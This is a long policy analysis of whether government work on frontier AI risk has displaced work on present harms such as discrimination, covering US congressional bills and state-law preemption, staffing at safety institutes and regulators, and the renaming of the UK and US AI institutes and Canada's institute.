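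The Science Committee's meeting in June also shows how quickly a committee can deal with both agendas. The committee approved ten AI bills in one day, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Besides the CAISI bill and the bill on labelling AI-generated content, they included a voluntary scheme for reporting flaws in AI systems, which could serve either agenda. Most of the rest dealt with research, education and training. The bills moved quickly because they mainly offered guidelines and grants. A bill that imposed duties on employers or developers would have met more resistance, and a different committee handles discrimination at work.

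Even when the committee had time for an amendment, the chair's party could block it. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to extend a bill on data centres to cover the effects of their energy and water use on nearby communities. She told the committee that the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered her amendment, so she didn't.

### The attempts to override state laws

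Federal preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can replace state laws with a national standard, or it can forbid states to regulate and set no standard of its own. Technology companies and the Trump administration want preemption because they don't want companies to have to follow different rules in every state.

The first serious attempt was a moratorium on state AI regulation in the tax and spending bill of 2025, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate rather than 60 votes. The House passed a ten-year moratorium. The Senate's version tied it to federal broadband grants, and states objected that this could put the whole $42.5 billion programme at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise and then turned against it. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposes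 preemption, quotes her as saying that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress has passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That December, supporters tried to put preemption in the defence bill. Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" but said they were looking for other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump then signed the executive order creating a task force to sue over state AI laws. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) had noted that an order would be much weaker than a law.

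In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that included preemption and asked Congress to enact it by year's end, according to the law firm Proskauer. House Republican leaders were meanwhile planning to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, which they hoped would attract Democratic votes, PYMNTS reported in *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026).

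The Great American AI Act took a narrower approach in June. Its 269-page draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost developers up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the office of Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner, described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft, though the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

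### Where preemption unites the two camps, and where it could divide them

The ACLU, the trade union federation AFL-CIO, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which concentrates on AI safety, usually work on different problems, but all opposed the draft's preemption clause. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he complained that existing state laws did "far more for Americans on issues like child safety and consumer protections". An advocate of the frontier-risk agenda was thus defending state laws on present harms instead of accepting a frontier law that would preempt them.

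This alliance is easiest to maintain when preemption threatens everyone and offers little in return, as the 2025 moratorium did. It is harder to maintain when a preemption bill also gives one side a federal law it wants.

The March 2026 plan would have offered supporters of the present-harm agenda federal protections for children. In exchange, a broad preemption clause could have overridden the frontier laws of California and New York. Blackburn's explanation in 2025 suggests that some legislators would accept such an exchange, because she objected only to blocking the states before Congress had acted.

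The Great American AI Act would partly work the other way. Most of the state rules it would override belong to the frontier-risk agenda, and it would replace them with a federal version. Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment and California's limits on using software to dismiss workers would probably survive, because they regulate what employers do. California would lose two measures that serve the present-harm agenda: a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. A law like the failed AB 2930 would be harder to classify, because it would have made developers assess their systems for discrimination, and a company could argue that this regulates development.

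The draft could also make the two agendas compete for state lawyers' time. Some state attorneys general already bring cases over biased lending software. Under the draft, state attorneys general would also keep the power to enforce the new frontier standards, according to Trahan's office.

If Congress passed a deal that gave up one agenda's state laws to obtain the other's federal law, the text would be a record of a choice between them. The immediate loss would be legal protections, not money or staff. No comparable record has emerged from the state legislatures. So far, preemption has mostly hurt the bills that contain it. Transformer judged that the preemption clause had "all but killed" the draft's chances in this Congress, and its sponsors then tried to pass parts of the draft separately. The CAISI bill got through committee without preemption.

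### What the next Congress may take up

Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), but will still be at least four votes short of ending debate on a contested bill. They will also need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

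John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, sent the letter on November 19 to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen ahead of the party's choice of majority leader. He asked for a "day-one plan" covering outside evaluation of AI, cyberattacks, biological risks and the accountability of AI companies. He also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human direction. He mentioned lost entry-level jobs, energy bills and farmers' water supplies, but not discrimination, fraud or privacy. The letter fits the critics' fear that frontier risk will come to be treated as the whole of AI policy, though one senator's letter does not set the party's programme.

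House Democrats have been preparing their own programme. Ted Lieu, one of the leaders of their AI commission, promised in June to finish a framework by the end of the year. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes pending bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches, and proposals to protect users' data and children's well-being. Congress will probably return to preemption too. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), the new Congress could produce a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

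Several senators want to give Congress more capacity to deal with AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona filed a resolution in September to create a Senate select committee with the power to subpoena AI executives, according to Faisal. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee that month (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Elissa Slotkin of Michigan prefers a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. A new committee could hold hearings on both agendas without taking time from existing committees, much as happened when Congress took up environmental policy. But its bills would still need time on the same Senate floor.

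Investigations will take up some of the new majority's time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the plans that members have announced and sorts them into ten groups, including data centres, government surveillance, and platforms, privacy and elections. As of late November, the most recent entry concerned the chipmaker Nvidia. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. The department houses CAISI, so the officials who answer questions about chips in the spring may be the same ones members want to consult about testing AI models.

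The new Congress may also need floor time in its first months for the unfinished 2027 spending bills.

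## Do regulators and safety institutes compete for the same specialists?

Testing bodies and enforcement agencies compete for the few people who can examine a machine-learning system and will work for a government salary. But US enforcement agencies have lost technical staff since 2024 mainly through dismissals and resignations, and the clearest moves between public bodies have been from the EU's AI Office to UK AISI.

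### Where the skills overlap

Many specialists who test frontier models would be of little use to a regulator. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated in September 2026, describes six small teams, including one that measures what models can do with chemistry and biology, one that tests how well they can hack, and one that studies how attackers can hijack AI agents. UK AISI has a similar team for chemistry and biology. One of its job notices, reposted as IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, required a security clearance largely restricted to UK nationals. The data protection regulator would be unlikely to hire a biologist who qualifies for that post to check a credit-scoring program.

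Enforcement agencies mostly need lawyers and investigators. More than 10,000 lawyers, about one in five of those who worked for the US government at the end of 2024, had left by March 2026, according to Steptoe's *Antitrust lawyer migrations implications for actions by federal and state agencies*. CAISI's small teams of engineers, scientists and security experts could have hired hardly any of them.

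Regulators and safety institutes overlap in their need for people who can test how AI systems behave in ordinary use. In December 2025, NIST advertised for someone to evaluate AI systems in settings such as the workplace, find out where they fail and check whether the tests themselves are sound (*Open CAISI Position for an AI Research Scientist*). Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked for the Justice Department's antitrust and civil rights divisions, describes a similar task in *How Technologists Can Help Regulators with Erie Meyer and Laura Edelson* (Sherman, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). She says the answer to a legal question can lie inside a machine-learning model, and that finding it requires testing the model under a range of conditions.

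For example, an analyst could submit 1,000 invented résumés to a hiring tool, resubmit them with only the applicants' ages changed, and compare the scores. CAISI could publish the results as an evaluation, and the EEOC could use them in a lawsuit. The statisticians whose jobs the EEOC eliminated in 2025 had some of the skills CAISI was advertising for that December.

Much of an enforcement technologist's work is less specialised. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the CFPB, recalled a case in which the size of a fine depended on how many people had seen a web page. The lawyers thought nobody could know, but she opened her browser's developer tools and showed them the code the company used to count visitors. *Working with Technologists* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), written by four former government technologists, advises state agencies to involve technologists in drafting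 subpoenas, reviewing evidence and designing remedies. An experienced web developer could do some of this work without being a plausible candidate for CAISI.

### What the jobs pay

UK AISI pays more than ordinary civil service salaries by adding a "technical talent allowance", which can be larger than the base salary. A 2025 notice for a data scientist, reposted by Jobijoba as *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, lists five levels of seniority. At the middle level, a base salary of £55,805 and an allowance of £49,195 to £59,195 bring the total to between £105,000 and £115,000. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary into a pension, according to AISI's *Careers*, which would add about £16,000 a year at that level.

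CAISI has less freedom to set pay. Its December 2025 job notice offered a salary between $120,579 and $195,200. The upper figure was also the 2025 ceiling for the General Schedule, the pay scale that covers most professional staff at the FTC and the EEOC, so CAISI could not outbid those agencies for their most senior people. The law that created the CFPB allows it to set its own pay.

The table converts the British figures at the autumn 2025 exchange rate. The EEOC figure is an estimated average cost per employee, calculated by dividing the $27.5 million the agency expected to save on pay and benefits in 2026 by the 224 full-time equivalents it expected to lose. It covers all kinds of staff, so it is only a rough guide to what a data analyst there would earn.

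| Employer | Yearly pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, data scientist | about $88,000 to $196,000 (£65,000 to £145,000) | Almost all nationalities |
| CAISI, research scientist | $120,579 to $195,200 | US citizens |
| AI Office, recent notices in autumn 2025 | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | EU citizens |
| FTC, General Schedule staff | up to $195,200 in 2025 | Usually US citizens |
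| EEOC, average employee | about $123,000, including benefits | Usually US citizens |
| AI company, new PhD | often about $390,000 | Depends on the company |
| AI company, senior researcher | $976,000 or more | Depends on the company |

The last two rows are based on the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. It reports that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the cap on most federal employees' pay, and that senior researchers receive at least five times the cap. The dollar amounts assume a cap of $195,200 and cover total pay, which at AI companies often includes shares. Shares are another obstacle to government hiring, because a researcher who owns part of an AI company may have a conflict of interest in a government job testing its models.

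The pay gap between AI companies and any public employer is therefore far larger than the gap between CAISI and the FTC. Even if CAISI closed, the EEOC would still offer a new PhD perhaps a third of what an AI company would pay.

Some people take the pay cut anyway. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming UK AISI's chief scientist, and in *Why I joined AISI* he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. Edelson said the Justice Department's offer was "just too interesting" to refuse. But people who join for such reasons do not necessarily stay long. UK AISI's careers page now lists both Irving and Yarin Gal, who was its research director, as former staff, and the institute has invited expressions of interest in the research director's job.

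Nationality rules also limit competition between public bodies. A German engineer could work for the AI Office or UK AISI but not CAISI, while an American could work for CAISI or UK AISI but not the AI Office. Only UK AISI can recruit technical staff from both of the others, and it can sponsor their visas.

### The AI Office's slow recruitment

At least two people left the AI Office for UK AISI in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts found by Transformer. Friederike Grosse-Holz, an early recruit to the office's safety unit, came from UK AISI. The unit's first employee, Jan Brauner, had helped draft the 2023 extinction statement.

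These moves are the clearest evidence that public bodies compete for AI specialists, but both employers test frontier models. Transformer does not report which units the two departing employees worked in. If they came from the compliance unit, which also handles high-risk systems and deepfakes, work on present harms may have lost some of their time too.

Pay was not the only reason the office struggled to hire. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that hiring took several months and that some applicants accepted other jobs while they waited. Officials were also under pressure to balance staff nationalities across the EU's 27 member states, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was a political preference and not a formal rule. In autumn 2025 the safety unit still had no head, and the office had not appointed its lead scientific adviser, although applications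 for that post had closed at least nine months earlier.

Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that many of the Europeans the AI Office would like to hire move to the United States for higher pay, or work in cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam. By August 2025 UK AISI, based in London, had about 250 employees, about 90 of them technical, while the AI Office had just over 125 in total. UK AISI had no law to enforce, so it could devote more of its hiring to researchers.

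National authorities will face the same shortage when they hire people to check high-risk systems. A regulator in Dublin or Madrid could plausibly lose a candidate to the AI Office, which would be closer to what the critics fear. But that candidate might go to Brussels to supervise how chatbots treat consumers, because the office now enforces rules on many AI systems as well as models.

### What happened to the technologists at the CFPB and FTC?

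The CFPB began hiring technologists in 2022. Their work included studying chatbots in consumer finance and whether AI tools clearly explained their decisions on mortgages and student loans. On February 13, 2025, the Trump administration dismissed up to 20 of them, according to Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. Erie Meyer, who had resigned as chief technologist six days earlier, said the dismissals covered all or nearly all of the team.

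The administration was cutting whole categories of staff, and the technologists were vulnerable because the CFPB had hired them as "term" employees. These employees had temporary contracts of between one and four years. They received the dismissal email, as did financial analysts and special advisers, according to American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB*. The bureau had dismissed about 73 probationary employees the day before, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Agency Breakdown Consumer Financial Protection Bureau CFPB* (2026), a timeline by a group that scrutinises federal appointees.

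A judge temporarily stopped further dismissals on February 14. By that October, Meyer said, the technologists had been "fired, unfired" several times. They were still employed, but she understood from court records that the bureau was not letting them do work such as supervising large technology companies that offer financial services. Staffing statistics could therefore include people whose skills the agency had stopped using.

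The FTC kept its technology team. Stephanie Nguyen, who had founded its Office of Technology, left in early 2025, and the agency replaced her with Jake Denton, a former researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Appoints Jake Denton as Chief Technology Officer* (2025). In October, Meyer said that several technologists hired under President Biden were still there. The office survived into 2026 with an acting chief, Ian Mason, as FTC's *Bureau Directors* shows. But the agency as a whole lost more than 100 employees in 2025 through the government's deferred resignation programme, Weingarten (2026) reported in *At what cost?*

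Neither of the two former chief technologists moved to frontier-risk work. Both became fellows at Georgetown Law (2025), and later at Columbia University's Center for Law and the Economy. Part of Nguyen's job there is to help state and local enforcers investigate harms to consumers and competition, according to the Center for Law and the Economy's *Stephanie Nguyen*. Edelson returned to teaching computer science. No public list shows where the less senior technologists went, so some may have joined a testing body or an AI company. Even so, the CFPB had dismissed its team before any such employer could have hired them away.

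State governments are a more obvious destination for dismissed federal technologists. Meyer estimated that about 20 state attorneys general had some technical staff by October 2025, and described the growth as impressive. If a technologist joins one of those offices, the federal government has lost a specialist, but that person is still working on present harms.

The FTC's shortage also predates any AI safety institute. Around 2021 it had only nine technologists and had struggled to recruit them for years, according to Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants*. Meyer had just left for the CFPB after a few months as the FTC's top technologist, so in that case one present-harm agency lost a specialist to another.

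### Outside money for government AI advisers

Private donors have funded some of the people who advise the US government on AI. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, placed the fellows. Critics feared that this network would focus Washington on long-term risks and divert Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies.

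Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risks. Even without such screening, its fellows could be disproportionately concerned about frontier risk, because people with that concern may be more likely to hear about and apply for a fellowship funded by a donor who shares it.

A fellow paid by a foundation adds a person to a senator's office without using money that could have gone to an adviser on discrimination. But the fellow could draw the senator's attention away from discrimination, especially if nobody offers equally cheap expertise on hiring software.

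A later complaint concerned White House hiring. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior adviser there from March 2021 to June 2022, used a little-known law to hire staff who went on to support policies favoured by Anthropic. Both Matheny and the staff had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. Some people called this a conflict of interest, which is a serious charge but different from displacement. In October 2022, the same White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which dealt mainly with discrimination, privacy and automated decisions.

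Enforcement agencies can use outside help too. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that states borrow experts from universities and civil society through exchanges, consulting agreements or "gifts of services". They also suggest U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that works with governments for free. A foundation that wanted more investigations of biased algorithms could therefore help states staff them, much as Open Philanthropy helped staff AI policy work in Washington.

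### The main rival for staff

The two agendas are most likely to compete for staff in Britain. UK AISI pays its technical employees about twice their base salary, so a regulator that could offer only the base salary would struggle to keep a good data scientist. Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority set their own pay and can presumably offer more than that. The £120 million the chancellor announced in October 2026 could also let the institute recruit more staff.

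So far, though, the institute's best-known recruits have come from outside the regulators. Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. The institute's interim director in 2025 had previously led AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. The institute advertised only eight openings in October 2026, and at least four of them were invitations to express interest. There is no recorded case of an investigation slowing because a regulator's analysts had left for the institute.

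In the United States, hiring rules and dismissals affect staffing more than competition between the two agendas does. The administration froze federal hiring in January 2025, and the freeze now has no end date, according to AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy. At federal science agencies, new recruits made up no more than 2 per cent of the workforce in 2025, while between 7 and 30 per cent of staff left. CAISI's December notice shows that some recruitment continued. But by the end of September 2026, none of its six teams was hiring, so it was unlikely to be taking analysts from the FTC.

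AI companies are the main competitors for the few specialists whom both regulators and safety institutes want, because they can pay several times as much as either. A higher salary cap would help both CAISI and the EEOC, but only if they were also allowed to hire.

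## What happens when one institution or budget serves both agendas?

Any competition between the two agendas should be easiest to see where one institution or budget serves both, because whoever is in charge can favour one without asking a legislature to cut the other. The United States, the UK and Canada all set up such arrangements in 2023 and 2024. In all three, work on discrimination later shrank or never began, while the testing of advanced models continued. Political decisions made for other reasons explain most of these losses, but the UK's institute comes close to being a case where frontier-risk work displaced present-harm work.

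### The US executive order of October 2023

The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. A single sentence near its start names fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and risks to national security as dangers of irresponsible AI use. GAO counted more than 100 requirements for federal agencies in the order. These were some of the main ones:

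| Agency | Task | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results | Frontier-risk |
| Energy Department | Build tools to test whether models could help with nuclear, chemical or biological threats | Frontier-risk |
| Justice Department | Coordinate civil-rights enforcement against discrimination by automated systems | Present-harm |
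| Labor Department | Advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI | Present-harm |
| Housing Department | Explain how fair housing law applies to tenant-screening software | Present-harm |
| NIST | Write guidelines on generative AI and on testing models by attacking them | Both |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Set rules for agencies' own use of AI | Mostly present-harm |

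The reporting duty in Biden's executive order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. He had less power over independent regulators such as the CFPB and FTC, so the order only encouraged them to act.

The order provided no money, so agencies had to do the extra work with their existing funds and staff. This made it likely that work on one agenda would displace work on the other, most of all at NIST, which had to work on both by the same deadline in July 2024. NIST published a guide to 12 risks of generative AI, ranging from help with chemical and biological weapons to harmful bias. On the same day, its safety institute published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. NIST evidently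 didn't have to abandon one agenda to finish its work on the other, though it may have put off work that the order didn't mention.

Biden also ordered a hiring drive, the "AI talent surge". A progress report in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, a document in the AGORA archive of AI policy, put the total at more than 150 hires in AI and related jobs, with special recruitment programmes due to bring in 94 people by the summer of 2024. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) found that agencies had carried out all 13 of the order's management and staffing requirements that it examined. But Daniel Ho, a law professor quoted by Stanford Law School, warned that the surge could become a "talent blip". The government had not produced a forecast of the AI staff it needed or a proper job category for them, although a law had required both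 more than a year and a half earlier.

None of these figures separates people hired to test models from those hired to look for discrimination. Many of the new employees would still have been on probation during the dismissals of early 2025. One of the recruiting programmes, the U.S. Digital Service, became the U.S. DOGE Service, which helped the administration try to shrink the government.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through a new order that cancelled 78 of Biden's actions. The revocation is in section 2(ggg), according to CounselStack's *Definitions*, an annotated copy of the federal AI statute. A second order three days later, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

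Both agendas lost work as a result. The Commerce Department had proposed but not finished a rule making developers report every quarter, and the reporting duty ended with the order. So did the instruction for the Justice Department to coordinate civil-rights enforcement against biased systems. The rules for agencies' own use of AI partly survived. OMB replaced them with two memoranda that, according to GAO, were meant to speed up the use and purchase of AI. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects, including on civil rights, but the new rules drop Biden's specific instruction to look for algorithmic discrimination.

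Trump's party had promised the revocation during the 2024 campaign, complaining in its platform that the order held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump later called the order an attempt to "paralyze this industry". Neither complaint was about moving resources from discrimination to catastrophic risk.

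Trump restored part of the frontier-risk agenda in June 2026 by signing an order on AI and cybersecurity, but he has not restored the civil-rights tasks. The order requires federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI systems, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). It asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. It is also far narrower than Biden's 2023 order, filling three pages of the Federal Register compared with 36.

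### The UK institute drops bias

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle also gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

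Fraud and child sexual abuse are present harms, and criminals already use AI for both. This means the institute dropped one present-harm subject but gave more attention to two others.

The institute had done some work on bias before. In February 2024 it reported that widely used image generators produced biased pictures. When asked for "a poor white person", they mostly showed people who were not white. AI's effects on society were one of the institute's main research areas, alongside dangerous capabilities, safeguards and loss of control.

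Its research on society continued after the change, but on other subjects. In December 2025 the institute published survey results showing that about a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support or companionship. It has also studied how well chatbots can change people's political opinions. Both concern AI that people already use, so the institute still studies more than future catastrophes under its new name.

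The grants changed more. In 2024 the institute announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic" safety, meaning AI's effects on the society and services around it. Projects could address deepfakes, misinformation or AI failures in finance and health care. The first fund after the change of name was worth £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and offered up to £200,000 per project, the same maximum as the earlier grants. Its subjects included misuse, protecting critical systems from failure and keeping humans in control of autonomous systems. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also mentioned strengthening society against emerging threats, which could include some of the older subjects.

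In July 2025 the institute and its partners added £15 million for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their developers intend. Overall, the later grants focus more on frontier risk than the first £8.5 million did. This isn't evidence that a project on bias lost its funding, because the first programme wasn't mainly about bias either. The government's best-known grants for work on bias came from the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which DSIT ran with the ICO and the EHRC outside the institute's budget. It offered about £400,000 for reducing bias in areas such as recruitment, finance and health care.

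Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. If they were right, bias was a small part of the work, so little was lost. Nobody has published how many people worked on each subject before and after February 2025, so outsiders can't check.

The change of government in Washington may be more relevant to the decision than the one in Britain, where Labour had been in power for seven months and had kept the word "Safety" until then. Kyle made his announcement less than four weeks after Trump took office, and three days after a summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation of AI and the US and the UK both declined to sign the final declaration. The timing suggests a wish to stay close to the Americans, but Kyle gave national security and economic growth as the reasons.

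### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American institute has had three names in three years.

| Name | In use from | Stated work |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2023 | Testing the most advanced models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, research on new risks and "known impacts" |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Voluntary testing for national security risks, assessment of foreign models, support for American industry |
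| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | The same, with "SI" in place of "AI" |

On May 29, 2025, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* that an early draft of the announcement kept "safety" in the institute's name and gave it largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would instead be called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". FedScoop nonetheless judged the centre's main role to be "more or less the same", and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

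They were right about model testing, but the rest of the remit shrank. In November 2024 the institute had hosted a meeting in San Francisco where governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, including fake sexual images. The centre's current mission, published by NIST, does not include AI-generated content or discrimination. The centre is supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems.

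The centre's output has followed the new remit. NIST lists evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek's in 2025 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The centre is also taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. Evaluators could use the same methods to study help with a biological weapon or help with homework, but the centre's remit makes the first more likely.

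The second renaming seems to have changed only the centre's name. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). It is the obvious explanation for the name CAISSI, although NIST has not published a reason. In June 2025, NIST described the centre as industry's main contact in government for "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems" (NIST, 2025). NIST has since changed only "AI systems" to "SI systems" in that sentence.

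Control of the centre may be changing more than its remit. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. If it goes ahead, the centre will lose some of its leaders to another part of the frontier-risk agenda.

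### What happened to fairness work at NIST?

NIST studied bias years before it had an AI safety institute. In 2019 it tested facial recognition software and found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces more often than white ones, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. It published a guide to managing bias in AI in 2022, and its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy systems. NIST continued this work after the institute was created in November 2023, including in its 2024 guide to generative AI.

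The pressure on the institute came from the new administration. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent a revised agreement to the outside organisations that worked with the institute. NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and asked for work on "reducing ideological bias". In July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The removal of "safety" along with "fairness" from the agreement suggests that its purpose was not to protect safety work at the expense of fairness work.

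Some fairness work may survive. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on September 30, 2026, still lists the risk framework. In May 2026, NIST also renamed its group of outside organisations the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), one of the consortium's six task groups is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, and another covers chemical and biological security. The bias group could spend its time on kinds of bias other than discrimination, because US intelligence agencies had already used the same name for a research programme on the weaknesses of language models, including false statements and leaks of sensitive information.

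### Canada's institute and its missing regulator

Canada's federal budget of April 2024 funded both agendas in the same package. It allocated C$50 million over five years to a new AI safety institute, and C$5.1 million for the 2025–26 financial year to an office that would begin enforcing the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

That law, part of a larger privacy bill, C-27, would have required companies to reduce the risks of harm and biased results from "high-impact" AI systems. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments to make clear that these included systems used in hiring, and to add duties for developers of general-purpose AI. The office would therefore have had some frontier-risk work too, though most of its cases would probably have concerned present harms.

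The institute's money averages C$10 million a year, about twice the office's yearly amount. Its total is almost ten times the office's, but the two sums cover different periods, so comparing the totals exaggerates any preference for frontier risk. The office would also have needed more money after its first year if Parliament had passed the law. Together, the two sums made up about 2 per cent of the C$2.4 billion package, most of which (C$2 billion) was for computing power.

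The institute opened in November 2024. On January 6, 2025, Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and ended the parliamentary session, so every government bill that had not passed lapsed, including C-27. The office had been promised funding for the financial year that began three months later. The commissioner who was to lead the office never gained the powers in the bill, but the institute, which needed no new law, continued.

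The Liberals stayed in power under Mark Carney after an election that April. In June, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, cited economic growth in saying that the country had to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and that he would not bring back C-27 as a whole. There is no public sign that the office's C$5.1 million went to the institute.

The government introduced C-27 in June 2022, and the amendments on general-purpose AI may have slowed it by giving members of Parliament more to study in committee. A critic could therefore argue that frontier risk delayed the law until it was too late. But the same amendments filled in the missing detail on hiring and other high-risk uses, and the committee first had to get through the bill's complete rewrite of Canada's privacy law.

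### Displacement or politics?

Trump ended tasks on both agendas under the US order on the same day, as part of a general rejection of Biden's policies, so this doesn't look like one agenda displacing the other. He didn't expand oversight of advanced models until more than 16 months later.

Separate institutions did not protect discrimination work from the same politics. The EEOC has its own statute and appropriation, yet it closed its disparate-impact cases. NIST's fairness researchers would probably have been easier to cut in 2025 if they had worked in their own agency.

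In Canada, the two agendas have unequal legal foundations. Ministers can open a testing institute with funding alone, but an office can't enforce a law until it passes. If a government falls halfway through a session, the present-harm agenda is therefore likely to lose more, even if nobody prefers the frontier-risk agenda.

The UK offers the strongest evidence that the two agendas compete. The institute's bias research and frontier work drew on the same staff and money, and the February 2025 announcement records a choice between them. But there is no evidence of how much bias research stopped or what the people doing it did next, and relations with Washington are a plausible third cause of the choice. Judging by the public record, frontier work probably displaced a small amount of bias research within this one institute, at a time when its budget was not growing much.

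Both governments also treated some present harms differently from others. Kyle dropped work on bias but created a new team to work on fraud and child sexual abuse. Trump abandoned disparate impact but signed the Take It Down Act against intimate deepfakes. This is the pattern we would expect from a political dispute about discrimination combined with wide agreement about crime, not from a rivalry between present and future dangers.

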